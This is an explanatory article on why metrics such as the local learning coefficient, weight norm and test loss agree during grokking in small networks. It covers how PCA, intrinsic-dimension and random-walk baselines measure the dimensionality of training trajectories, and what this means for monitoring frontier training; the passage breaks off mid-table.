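# Why many training metrics agree in small models, and what that means for monitoring frontier training

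## Three metrics that agree, and why the agreement is hard to interpret

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights over thousands or millions of small steps until the function does something useful. People who train networks track this process with metrics, which are numbers they can compute from the model along the way, such as its error on a set of examples, the overall size of its weights, or its score on a test. In small networks, many metrics rise and fall together during training, including some that have no obvious connection.

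The agreement between these metrics starts to matter when someone wants to use one of them as a monitor. A monitor is a metric with an alarm rule, such as pausing the run if the metric falls by a fifth within a thousand steps. It takes little compute to test a safety monitor on a toy model, a network small enough to train many times and study in full. If the monitor works there, someone still has to judge what that success shows about a frontier run, meaning the training of one of the most capable models of the day. That is much harder to judge if a dozen other metrics would have set off the alarm at the same moment.

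### The vocabulary of training

Training usually starts from random weights. At each step, a program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the network's answers are bad. The program then computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, which is called a gradient step. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient from a small random batch of examples, while Adam also rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. Many recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The usual measure of the weights' overall size is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Every so often the program saves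 a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that researchers can compute metrics on it later.

Training data are the examples used to compute the gradient steps. Test data are examples the researcher holds back from training, so a network that has only memorized its training data has a low training loss and a high test loss.

*Controllable AI* (2026) describes three standard stages of training a large language model. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns from a huge general corpus and acquires most of its abilities. Supervised fine-tuning then continues on a much smaller, curated set of demonstrations of the wanted behavior. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a reward function scores them, and the optimizer changes the weights to raise the expected score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),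 capability gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The toy models below are trained in only one stage, on one fixed dataset.

### The grokking plot

The toy task here is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face with $p$ hours. With $p = 53$, the sum of 50 and 10 is 7. There are only $p^2$ possible questions (2,809 here), so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported that networks trained on small artificial tasks sometimes fit their training data early, do no better than chance on the test data for a long time, and then climb to perfect test accuracy. This pattern is now called grokking, and it depends on the training settings. Google PAIR, a research group, trained over a thousand small models on a simpler task and reported that with too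 little weight decay a network never gets past memorizing, while with a lot of it, training and test loss fall together without a delay.

Stan van Wingerden, of the research group Timaeus, trained a small network that groks and posted a plot of its progress on the forum LessWrong. The plot showed the test loss and an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of model complexity. The LLC curve closely tracked the test loss, even though the estimate used only training data.

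The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through volume. Take a point where the loss has reached a local minimum, and allow the loss to be worse by a small amount $\epsilon$. The nearby weight settings that stay within this allowance fill some volume $V(\epsilon)$. As the allowance shrinks, so does the volume, and in the simplest case it follows

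$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and the exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. For a round bowl, $L = w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the allowed region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. For the much flatter valley $L = w_1^2 w_2^4$ the LLC is $1/4$. Cut the allowance to a sixteenth, and the bowl loses fifteen sixteenths of its allowed area while the valley loses about half. In words, the LLC is roughly the number of extra bits of precision that it takes to halve an already small error. A lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum, with more room to move the weights at no cost, and in this sense a simpler model.

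Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space with thousands of dimensions. The estimator of Lau and colleagues starts a noisy random walk at the checkpoint, keeps it nearby with a penalty on distance, and records how much worse the loss is on average along the walk:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\,\big(\text{average loss nearby} - \text{loss at the checkpoint}\big)$$

with $n$ the number of training examples. Strictly, the definition applies only at a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is generally not one. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the estimator throughout training anyway, including on a language model of about 3 million parameters, and got stable values as long as the distance penalty was strong enough.

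The plot was exciting partly because, in theory, an ideal Bayesian learner's expected generalization error is $\lambda/n$ to leading order. But van Wingerden pointed out that SGD is not Bayesian inference, and that taking more steps on a fixed dataset is not the same as seeing more data, so the theory did not guarantee the match. Van Wingerden took the match as a good sign for applying the theory to ordinary training.

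A commenter then asked how well "unprincipled metrics" would do, and suggested the L2 norm of the weights and the average log probability on the training set. Another user, Experience Machine, reran the experiment with nearly the same settings, but trained on half of the questions and used that whole half at every step to make the grokking faster and more consistent. The weight norm followed much the same curve, and the few runs all looked alike. Experience Machine was not surprised, reasoning that training a toy model like this does not contain "so many bits of interesting information", so a variety of metrics might well capture it. Van Wingerden made the same plot, got a very similar result, and concluded that both metrics "measure basically the same thing in this setup", but pointed to other setups where they differ.

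The match between LLC and test loss has since held up on a larger sample. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, averaged over 100 random seeds of a two-layer network on addition modulo 53 and found that the LLC from training data closely tracks the validation loss (loss on held-out examples). They also tracked the Hessian trace, a standard measure of how sharply the loss curves around a point. It moved closely with the LLC until grokking was over. After that, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the Hessian trace began to rise, so the two metrics would have looked interchangeable if the experiment had stopped when test accuracy reached its maximum.

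### Putting a number on agreement

The usual measure of agreement between two metrics is a correlation coefficient. Suppose someone has values $x_i$ and $y_i$ of two metrics at a series of checkpoints, with averages $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear relation. Rank correlation, most commonly Spearman's, replaces each value with its rank and then applies the same formula, so it is 1 whenever one metric always rises with the other, even if the relation isn't linear.

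Two quantities that change steadily over time can easily have high Pearson and rank correlations. For example, the step number $t$ and its square, taken at many evenly spaced steps from zero, have a Pearson correlation of about 0.97 and a rank correlation of exactly 1. Both coefficients were designed for independent observations, but successive checkpoints of one run are far from independent because each starts where the last one stopped.

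### Cause, common cause or shared trend

Later in the thread, someone asked whether the LLC drives the norm and the test loss, the norm drives the other two, or another factor drives all three. The metrics may also merely drift over the same period.

The argument that the weight norm is a cause goes back to *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). Plotted against the weight norm, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network with a large norm can therefore fit its training data while its test loss stays high, until weight decay reduces the norm to the range where test loss is low.

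Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by controlling the norm directly. Without intervention, their network for addition modulo 59 grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then repeated the run from the same starting weights, and from a point after memorization they rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The network took a median of 1,492 steps to grok with the norm held at 46.4, 4,077 steps at 54.6, and 27,925 steps at 71.0. An eightfold change in learning rate (the size of the steps) changed these times by a factor of only about 1.7 to 3.2. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back to where it would have been.

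So the norm does influence when this network generalizes, but the two curves no longer agree once the norm is clamped. In the clamped runs, the norm stays constant while test accuracy rises from poor to at least 90%, so a monitor that relied on a fall in the norm would miss the change. One metric can therefore affect another without being a reliable substitute for it. The influence was also considerably weaker in a small transformer with LayerNorm, which rescales a network's internal signals and so cancels much of the effect of weight size. Transformers for language normally contain an operation of this kind.

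The argument for the LLC as a cause is theoretical. Among regions of weight space that fit the training data equally well, the Bayesian posterior comes to concentrate in the one with the lowest LLC. Cullen and colleagues interpret grokking as a move from a memorizing region with a high LLC to a generalizing region with a lower one. They distinguish which region is favored from when SGD reaches it, and their theory covers only the first. An equivalent of Truong's clamp is also hard to imagine, since no simple operation sets the LLC to a chosen value and leaves everything else unchanged.

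A common cause seems to me the wrong thing to rule out early, and the obvious candidate is weight decay.

 *The Geometry of Grokking* has a miniature version that anyone can check by hand.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains a model with two weights, which predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, on the single example $1 + 1 = 2$. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit that example perfectly. Training first reaches weights near $(0, 2)$, which don't add correctly in general, and then weight decay moves them along the line of perfect fits to about $(1, 1)$, which is addition. A point on the line can be written as $(1-d,\ 1+d)$, and its squared norm is $2 + 2d^2$. If the test inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared test error is $2d^2$. These two metrics differ by a constant, so their correlation along the line is exactly 1. They change together because weight decay changes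 $d$, and both depend only on $d$. The LLC of the training loss is $1/2$ at every point on the line.

Participants in the thread leaned towards an explanation of this kind. One knew of no general theoretical reason for the LLC and the norm to be related, and guessed that in the grokking example the simpler solution just happens to have the smaller norm. Another recalled that regularization (here, pressure towards small weights) seemed enough to explain the dynamics.

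Networks trained on modular addition behave less simply than the two-weight model. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the norm is still growing while test accuracy climbs from around 70% to nearly 100%, because the loss gradient scales the weights up faster than weight decay can shrink them. The norm falls only during a slow final cleanup phase. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grok without any weight decay while their norm rises throughout training. The agreement in the thread therefore depends on the training recipe, and under another recipe the norm and the test loss can move in opposite directions.

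The runs in which the norm keeps rising also show how easily metrics can share a trend, since even a step counter rises throughout training. Test loss and LLC in the thread share a more detailed pattern, because both rise during memorization and fall during generalization. But one rise and one fall is still a very simple shape, so metrics that respond to both memorization and generalization have little room to differ. This is the point of the remark about bits of information, and we can make it precise by measuring a run's effective dimension, the number of directions that account for most of its movement.

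These explanations can all be partly true of the same run, but they have different consequences for monitoring. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the LLC drops sharply, and it caught every case of grokking in the toy model. If the LLC was tracking the effect of weight decay, the result carries over only to runs where weight decay has the same effect late in training, on data the model has already fitted. If the weight norm was controlling the timing, the relationship may not hold in models with normalization layers. And if any metric with one rise and one fall would have caught the same cases, the toy experiment gives no reason to use the LLC, which requires a long random walk at every checkpoint, instead of the weight norm, which requires only one sum.

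## Measuring how many directions a training run uses

A network with a million weights is a point in a million-dimensional space, and training moves that point along a path called its trajectory. The path might pass through thousands of dimensions or stay close to a straight line. To measure how many dimensions it uses, most researchers run principal component analysis on saved checkpoints. Researchers also use three other methods, and the four can give very different counts for the same network. Principal component analysis can also mislead, because even a path of purely random steps looks low-dimensional under it.

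### PCA on saved weights

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and continues until no variation is left. These directions are the principal components.

For a training run, the points are checkpoints. Write the $D$ weights of each checkpoint as one long row and stack the $T$ rows into a table $X$. Subtract each column's average from that column, a step known as centring, so that the analysis measures movement around the average position. Then compute all the dot products between rows,

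$$G = XX^{\top}$$

and find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ of this table. Each eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along one component, so component $k$ holds a share $\lambda_k / \sum_i \lambda_i$ of the total. Textbooks often start from $X^{\top}X$, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues, but for a million weights that table has a trillion entries, while $G$ has only $T^2$.

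This measurement requires choosing which weights go into the rows. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, saved the attention matrices of a small transformer every 100 steps and ran PCA on each matrix separately. (A transformer is the architecture behind most language models, and attention is the part that passes information between positions in the input.) A low count for one matrix doesn't show whether the different matrices move together. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, instead flattened each checkpoint into a single row.

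PCA results also depend on the choice of checkpoints. After centring, $T$ checkpoints give at most $T-1$ components. PCA weights every checkpoint equally, so if a run spends 90% of its time on a plateau and the program saves at even intervals, the result mostly describes the plateau.

Centring looks like a technicality, but it can change the answer a great deal. Some analyses subtract the initial weights from every checkpoint and stop there. The rows then hold displacements $x_t$ from the start, with average $m$, and the analysis works from

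$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t x_t x_t^{\top} = \text{covariance} + m\,m^{\top}$$

The extra term is the average displacement, counted as variation. Suppose a run moves quickly to a spot 10 units from its start and then jitters around it, with variance 1 in each of ten directions. Centred PCA gives ten equal components, each with 10% of the variance. Without centring, the total becomes $100 + 10 = 110$, and the direction from the start to the new spot holds 101 of it, or 92%. Both descriptions are correct, but the second mainly reflects that the weights moved away from their starting point.

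The last choice is how to turn the list of shares into one number. One option is to count the components needed to reach 90%, 95% or 99% of the variance. Another is the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which equals 4 when four components have equal variance and nothing else varies, and 1 when all the variance lies on one line. With shares of 90%, 5% and 5% it is 1.23. Squaring makes small components nearly irrelevant, so the participation ratio depends on the few largest directions, whereas a 99% count depends heavily on the long tail of small ones. In the jitter example, the participation ratio is 10 with centring and about 1.2 without. A report of "effective dimension" therefore means little until it states the formula, the threshold and the centring.

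### PCA on predictions

Training runs are hard to compare by their weights. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections moves a network to a different point in weight space but leaves the function it computes unchanged. Networks with different architectures don't even share a weight space. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by comparing predictions.

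They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of the 50,000 training images, a network outputs ten probabilities that sum to 1, so its full set of predictions is a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The distance between two models $u$ and $v$ is the Bhattacharyya distance, averaged over the $N$ images:

$$d(u,v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\log\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

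Here $p_u^n(c)$ is the probability that model $u$ gives to class $c$ for image $n$. The inner sum is 1 when the two models agree completely on an image and shrinks as their predictions diverge. Mao and colleagues rejected some more familiar distances because these multiply the agreement over all images. With 50,000 factors below 1, the product is practically zero for almost any pair of models, so all pairs look equally far apart. The logarithm turns that product into a sum and keeps the differences visible.

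The next step is to fill a table $\mathcal{D}$ with the distances between all pairs of models, centre its rows and columns, and multiply by $-\tfrac12$ to get a new table $W$. If the entries were squared straight-line distances, the eigenvalues of $W$ would be exactly those of centred PCA. With Bhattacharyya distances, some eigenvalues come out negative. A direction with a negative eigenvalue reduces the distance between points that differ along it, which is impossible in ordinary space but causes no trouble in the algebra. It does mean that there is no total variance to take shares of. Mao and colleagues therefore report "explained stress", which for the top $d$ dimensions is

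$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d}\lambda_k^2}{\sum_{k}\lambda_k^2}}$$

with the eigenvalues sorted by size, ignoring sign. Explained stress measures how well the top dimensions reproduce the table $W$. Because the formula squares the eigenvalues, many small directions count for much less than they do in a variance share. Take one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1. The first direction holds 50% of the variance, but its explained stress is 90%. So a stress figure and a variance figure are not comparable, even when both appear as a percentage beside the words "top three dimensions".

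The team trained 2,296 configurations, which differed in architecture, size, optimizer, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random seed. They saved each about 70 times, more often early in training, when models change fastest, which gave 151,407 models. The top three dimensions explained 76% of the stress and the top 50 explained 98%. On ImageNet, a harder image collection with a thousand classes, the corresponding figures for 792 models were 84% and 96%. Networks with different architectures followed distinguishable paths, while the optimizer and regularization made little difference. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of similar design and got further along it per step.

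Some of this agreement is expected, because most of these networks started close to uniform guessing and finished close to the correct labels for the training images, so their paths had nearly the same endpoints. But the paths also bent away from the shortest route between those endpoints in similar ways. Some networks started in quite different places because the team had first trained them on random labels, yet they soon joined the others. These similarities are in the networks' predictions on images, and they don't show how the weights moved.

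The distance-table method also works on weights. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) compressed the training trajectory of a handwritten-digit classifier with about 50,000 weights to a single number per step. That number changed smoothly at a small learning rate and fluctuated irregularly at a large one. It also correctly showed when tiny differences in the starting weights would grow exponentially. The number preserved these features of training but did not follow the loss point for point, which it was not intended to do.

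### Training inside a random subspace

PCA describes the path that a run took. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked instead how few adjustable numbers a network needs in order to learn its task. They write the weights as

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the random initial weights, $P$ is a fixed random table with $D$ rows and $d$ columns, and $z$ holds $d$ numbers that start at zero. The optimizer may change only $z$. The network still has all $D$ of its weights, but they can move only within a random $d$-dimensional slice of the full space.

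A toy problem with 1,000 weights shows what the method measures. The loss is zero when the first hundred weights add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to the tenth hundred. These ten conditions leave a flat region of solutions with 990 dimensions. A random slice almost surely meets this region if it has at least ten dimensions and almost surely misses it otherwise. The intrinsic dimension is therefore $1000 - 990 = 10$, the number of conditions that training has to satisfy.

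For a real network, Li and colleagues raise $d$ step by step and record the intrinsic dimension as the value where accuracy first reaches 90% of what ordinary training achieves. They first tried 100%, but matching a carefully tuned network could take nearly all $D$ dimensions, and tiny changes in accuracy greatly changed the result. At the 90% level, a fully connected network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. A convolutional network (a type designed for images) with 44,426 weights needed about 290. Across twenty fully connected networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33.

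These counts describe the set of solutions. An ordinary run need not stay inside a random 750-dimensional slice, and its path may have far fewer than 750 important directions. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) instead takes the slice from the directions of an earlier training run, which cuts the required dimension by about a factor of ten and brings accuracy almost up to that of ordinary training. This method requires doing the earlier run first.

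The measured value also depends on how well the optimizer works under the restriction. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) notes that a slice may contain a solution that training fails to find, so the estimate changes with the learning rate, the optimizer and the loss counted as good enough. To reduce the effect of lucky runs, it accepts a dimension only if at least three of the next five tested dimensions also succeed. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) studied networks that learn to satisfy the equations of a physical system and matched the full network's loss with ten dimensions, although training took longer to converge. This value of ten and the 750 for handwritten digits are both valid, but they come from different tasks and different rules for success.

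### Hidden Markov models

The fourth method uses a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints of many runs into a few discrete states. The model assumes that a process is always in one of $K$ unobserved states. Each state produces measurements around its own typical values, and each possible move between states has a fixed probability at every step.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained each of their networks with 40 random seeds and computed 14 metrics at every checkpoint, such as the average L1 and L2 norms of the layers and the means and variances of the weights. They used metrics because fitting a model of states and transitions to the weights themselves would require far too much data. They rescaled each metric to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then used a standard algorithm to find the states and transition probabilities that best fit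 the sequences. To choose the number of states, $K$, they held out a fifth of the runs and minimized the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes every extra parameter. They then drew the result as a map, with states as points and observed moves between them as arrows.

In the map for modular addition, all runs share a starting state and a final state, but some move directly between them and others pass through one or two states on the way. Runs on the direct route generalized soonest, and their L2 norm dropped by 1.68 standard deviations as they moved to the final state. On the slower routes, the first drop was either smaller (0.59) or larger (2.08). Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and if more time spent there is associated with later convergence. They identify detours by regression after the runs have finished, which describes differences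 in convergence time but doesn't forecast them.

For image classification on CIFAR-100, all 40 runs followed a single chain of states, and the L1 and L2 norms rose at every transition. Here the map mostly divides a steady trend into segments. Even a path along one straight line can produce several states, so the number of states does not measure the number of dimensions. The method's strength is comparing runs, since PCA on one run cannot show that another seed would have taken a different route. Its weakness for studying agreement between metrics is that it uses only the metrics someone chose to include. If all 14 respond to the overall size of the weights, the states will mainly correspond to different weight sizes.

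### How few components grokking runs need

The most detailed recent counts for grokking come from the two papers by Xu. In the 2025 paper, Xu trained transformers on addition, multiplication and $x^2 + y^2$ at the same time, all modulo 97. Xu used three model sizes, from 315,000 to 2.2 million weights, and five settings of weight decay, and the networks grokked in all 15 combinations. The first component accounted for 90 to 97% of the trajectory's variance.

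To test whether the leading components were enough to rebuild the trained network, Xu then took the total change in weights over training, kept only the part that lies along the first $k$ components, added that part to the initial weights and measured accuracy. Two to six components were enough to reach 95% of the original accuracy on all three tasks in every condition. Reaching 99% took between 3 and 16 components in most conditions, but more than 30 for the largest model at two of the five weight-decay settings. This was mainly because of the quadratic task, where accuracy quickly reached about 97% of the original and then rose slowly as further small components were added.

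Components that hold a small share of the variance can strongly affect what the network does. In one condition, three components gave only 57% accuracy and five gave 94%, although three components generally held more than 96% of the variance. The effect was more extreme when Xu compressed each weight matrix separately. Keeping the 50 largest directions in each matrix preserved about 88% of the squared size of the change, but accuracy stayed at chance. Discarding the small components because the others hold "97% of the variance" may therefore remove the changes a safety monitor is meant to detect.

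The rebuilding test also uses information from the end of the run. Its components come from the finished trajectory, including the last checkpoints, so they already point towards the final weights. The test shows that the run can be compressed afterwards, which is weaker than showing that training could have happened within those few directions.

An experiment in Xu's 2026 paper comes closer to that second question. From step 500, after the network had memorized its training data, Xu removed every part of the gradient outside 16 directions found by PCA on an earlier run. None of 12 runs grokked, and confining training to 16 random directions also failed. Elsewhere, the paper builds a basis of 16 directions, two for each of four attention matrices in each of two layers. If the experiment used that basis, the rest of the network was frozen too, which makes the failure less informative. Still,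 a high variance share doesn't show that the leading directions alone are enough to learn the task.

### A random walk also looks low-dimensional

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) works out what PCA gives for a path with no preferred direction. This provides a baseline for judging whether finding 90% of the variance in one component reveals anything specific to neural networks.

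Take a walk of $n$ steps, each of length 1 in a random direction, in a space with far more than $n$ dimensions. Two random directions in such a space are almost exactly at right angles. The dot product of two different steps is therefore close to 0, and that of a step with itself is 1. The position $x_t$ is the sum of the first $t$ steps, so the dot product of two positions simply counts the steps they have in common:

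$$x_s \cdot x_t \approx \min(s,t)$$

This is the table $G$ that PCA starts from, and almost no randomness is left in it. Its inverse is very simple, with 2 along the diagonal, −1 on either side and 0 everywhere else, apart from one corner. Tables of this form have waves as their eigenvectors. Slow waves have the smallest eigenvalues in the inverse table and therefore the largest in $G$. After centring, for a long walk,

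$$\lambda_k \approx \frac{1}{2\left[1-\cos(\pi k/n)\right]} \approx \frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the share of component $k$ is

$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first component holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give rounded figures of 60% for the first and 80% for the two together, though the sum is 76%. Without centring, the eigenvalues are proportional to $1/(k-\tfrac12)^2$, which makes the walk look even simpler.

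| Long random walk in very many dimensions | Centred | Measured from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component | 61% | 81% |
| Share of the first two | 76% | 90% |
| Components needed for 95% | 12 | 5 |
| Components needed for 99% | 61 | 21 |
| Participation ratio | 2.5 | 1.5 |

A walk that uses every available dimension fully thus has an effective dimension of 2.5, 12 or 61, depending on the summary. The result holds even when the noise is unequal across directions, as long as it covers many more dimensions than there are steps. Momentum, which makes each step partly repeat the previous one, does not change the result in the limit of a long walk. In a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the shares matched the formula closely.

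Plots of these components are misleading in the same way. The position along component $k$ is a cosine wave in time that completes $k/2$ cycles over the walk. The walk therefore appears to travel steadily from one end to the other along the first component, and to go out and come back along the second. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, because $\cos 2\phi = 2\cos^2\phi - 1$. Published plots of training trajectories often show such an arc, which readers can easily mistake for a turning point in the run.

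The grokking results are less striking when compared with these reference values. The 2025 paper subtracts the initial weights and describes no centring, so its 90 to 97% should be compared with 81%. The 2026 paper centres its columns, so the 68 to 83% it finds in the first component should be compared with 61%. Both sets of runs are more directed than a random walk, but by a moderate margin. Xu reports that the first component's share in the 2026 runs is 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline. This rules out chance, but it doesn't mean the gap is large. Random walks in very many dimensions hardly differ from one another, so even a few percentage points amount to many standard deviations.

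A steady push in one direction is enough to produce such an excess. Suppose each of $n$ steps consists of a random part of length 1 and a constant push of length $v$. After centring, the push contributes about $v^2n^3/12$ to the sum of squares and the random part contributes about $n^2/6$, so the ratio between them is about $v^2n/2$. If the push is one tenth as long as the random part, the ratio after 1,000 steps is 5, and the push accounts for 83% of the variance. After 100 steps it accounts for a third. The first component's share therefore grows with the length of the run even if the training does not change, so shares from runs of different lengths cannot be compared directly.

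Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found this pattern when they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. PCA on that many weights was infeasible, so they first projected the weights onto 30,000 random directions, which roughly preserves distances. The variances of the principal components generally matched those of a random walk, except that the first was much larger, particularly near the end of training.

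A free random walk isn't always the right comparison, because the loss can pull the weights back towards a minimum. The walk then spreads freely at first but settles at a roughly fixed distance from the minimum, and PCA finds its variance spread over many components. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) measured this confinement in one layer of a language model for code. Under an optimizer like Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step, so a free walk of $n$ steps would move it by about $\eta\sqrt{n}$. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 0.65 of that distance early in training and 0.30 late. Compared with a confined walk, a first component holding 61% of the variance would be strong evidence that the weights were moving in a consistent direction. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein argue that the directions with the weakest pull come to dominate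 PCA, and the walk still looks free along those directions. The free walk is a reasonable baseline for a first check.

### Building a matched random-walk baseline

The formula assumes a very long walk with equal steps. Real trajectories have a limited number of saved points with uneven gaps, so they need a baseline with the same features. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) built one for trajectories of a single input embedding, the list of numbers that stands for one token (a word or piece of a word). The language model's weights stay frozen while the optimizer adjusts the embedding until the model can reproduce a given text from it. The text grows by one token at a time, and the embedding at the end of each stage is one point on the path. The baseline works equally well for checkpoints of weights from an ordinary training run.

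They measure the length of every jump between consecutive points, shuffle these lengths, and give each one a random direction. Adding up the new jumps produces an artificial path with the same number of points and the same jump sizes as the real one. They then apply the same PCA to both paths and count the components needed for 99% of the variance.

| Frozen model | Average number of stages | Components, real path | Components, random walk |
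|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 38 | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 53 | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 335 | 33.2 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,438 | 82.8 | 51.3 |

For the three smaller models, the real path needs 11 to 18% fewer components than the random one, so most of its apparent simplicity would appear in any sum of random jumps. For the largest model, the real path needs 83 components and a matched random walk needs only 51. The real path therefore spreads over more directions than chance would produce, even though 83 is small compared with the space's 4,096 dimensions. The random-walk column also shows that the general formula, which predicts about 61 components in every row, is a poor substitute for a matched baseline.

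The number of directions a path uses also depends on choices that have little to do with the result. When Tarasov and colleagues raised the learning rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.1 to 1.0, the count rose from 74 to 187, while the amount of text the embedding could hold changed much less. When they let the text grow by 128 tokens per stage on the 1.7B model, the count fell from 33 to about 2 because the path had only a handful of points. They also found that starting from the same point and using different learning rates on the same text led to equally good embeddings that lie far apart in largely unrelated directions, so the set of solutions is much wider than the low dimension of a single path suggests.

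For weights, where the number of dimensions is usually far larger than the number of checkpoints, there is a shortcut that needs no simulation. If $\ell_i$ is the distance between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$, the argument about right angles gives the baseline's table of dot products directly:

$$G_{st} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{\min(s,t)} \ell_i^2$$

The next step is to centre this table exactly as for the real data and find its eigenvalues. Keeping the jumps in their true order helps when the learning rate falls over the run, because a walk with shrinking steps has a different spectrum from one with steady steps. For the Llama path, with 1,438 points in 4,096 dimensions, random jumps are not close enough to perpendicular to each other, so simulation is safer.

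A walk in random directions has no overall drift, so a training run that moves steadily in one direction will beat it on the first component. Tarasov and colleagues use a second baseline that is harder to beat, which keeps the size and direction of the real jumps and shuffles only their order. The shuffled path has the same start and end points as the real one, and therefore the same drift, so any remaining difference comes from the order of the jumps. In the Llama paths, small jumps were clustered together, with occasional large ones between clusters, and this clustering exceeded the shuffled baseline in every sample. In the two smallest models, it did so in only 10 to 12% of samples. A run that beats the first baseline and matches the second has a consistent direction, but the test detects no further structure in the order of its steps.

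## Why training runs concentrate in few directions

Whether larger runs also concentrate in few directions depends on the cause. Researchers have proposed the training data, the curvature of the loss and the optimizer as causes. The explanation based on data is the best developed, though mostly for simple models. Experiments have largely refuted the original argument based on curvature, and the main evidence for the optimizer is weaker than it first appears.

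### Data with a few strong patterns

A deep network can fit almost any set of labels, even random ones, so limited flexibility can't explain why its predictions stay on a narrow path. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* that the task keeps them there. They study linear models, which predict a weighted sum of the inputs and which they can analyze exactly. When trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, these models followed paths through prediction space much like those of the deep networks the group had mapped in 2023. A low-dimensional map built from the linear models alone also represented the deep networks well.

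Write $r_t$ for the list of residuals (prediction minus target, one per training example) after $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$. For a linear model,

$$r_t = (I - \alpha K)^t\, r_0, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{n}$$

where $x_i$ is the input of example $i$, $n$ is the number of examples and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern across the training examples, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is large when the pattern is strong in the inputs. Every step multiplies the residual along that pattern by $1 - \alpha\lambda$, so the model learns strong patterns first.

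With a learning rate of 0.5, each step multiplies the residuals along three patterns with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01 by 0.5, 0.95 and 0.995, respectively. If the true weights are random, the typical size of the target along a pattern is proportional to $\sqrt\lambda$, so a model that initially predicts zero starts with residuals of about 1, 0.32 and 0.10.

| Steps | Residual, $\lambda = 1$ | Residual, $\lambda = 0.1$ | Residual, $\lambda = 0.01$ | Participation ratio of the path so far |
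|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | – |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.095 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.061 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0007 | 2.0 |

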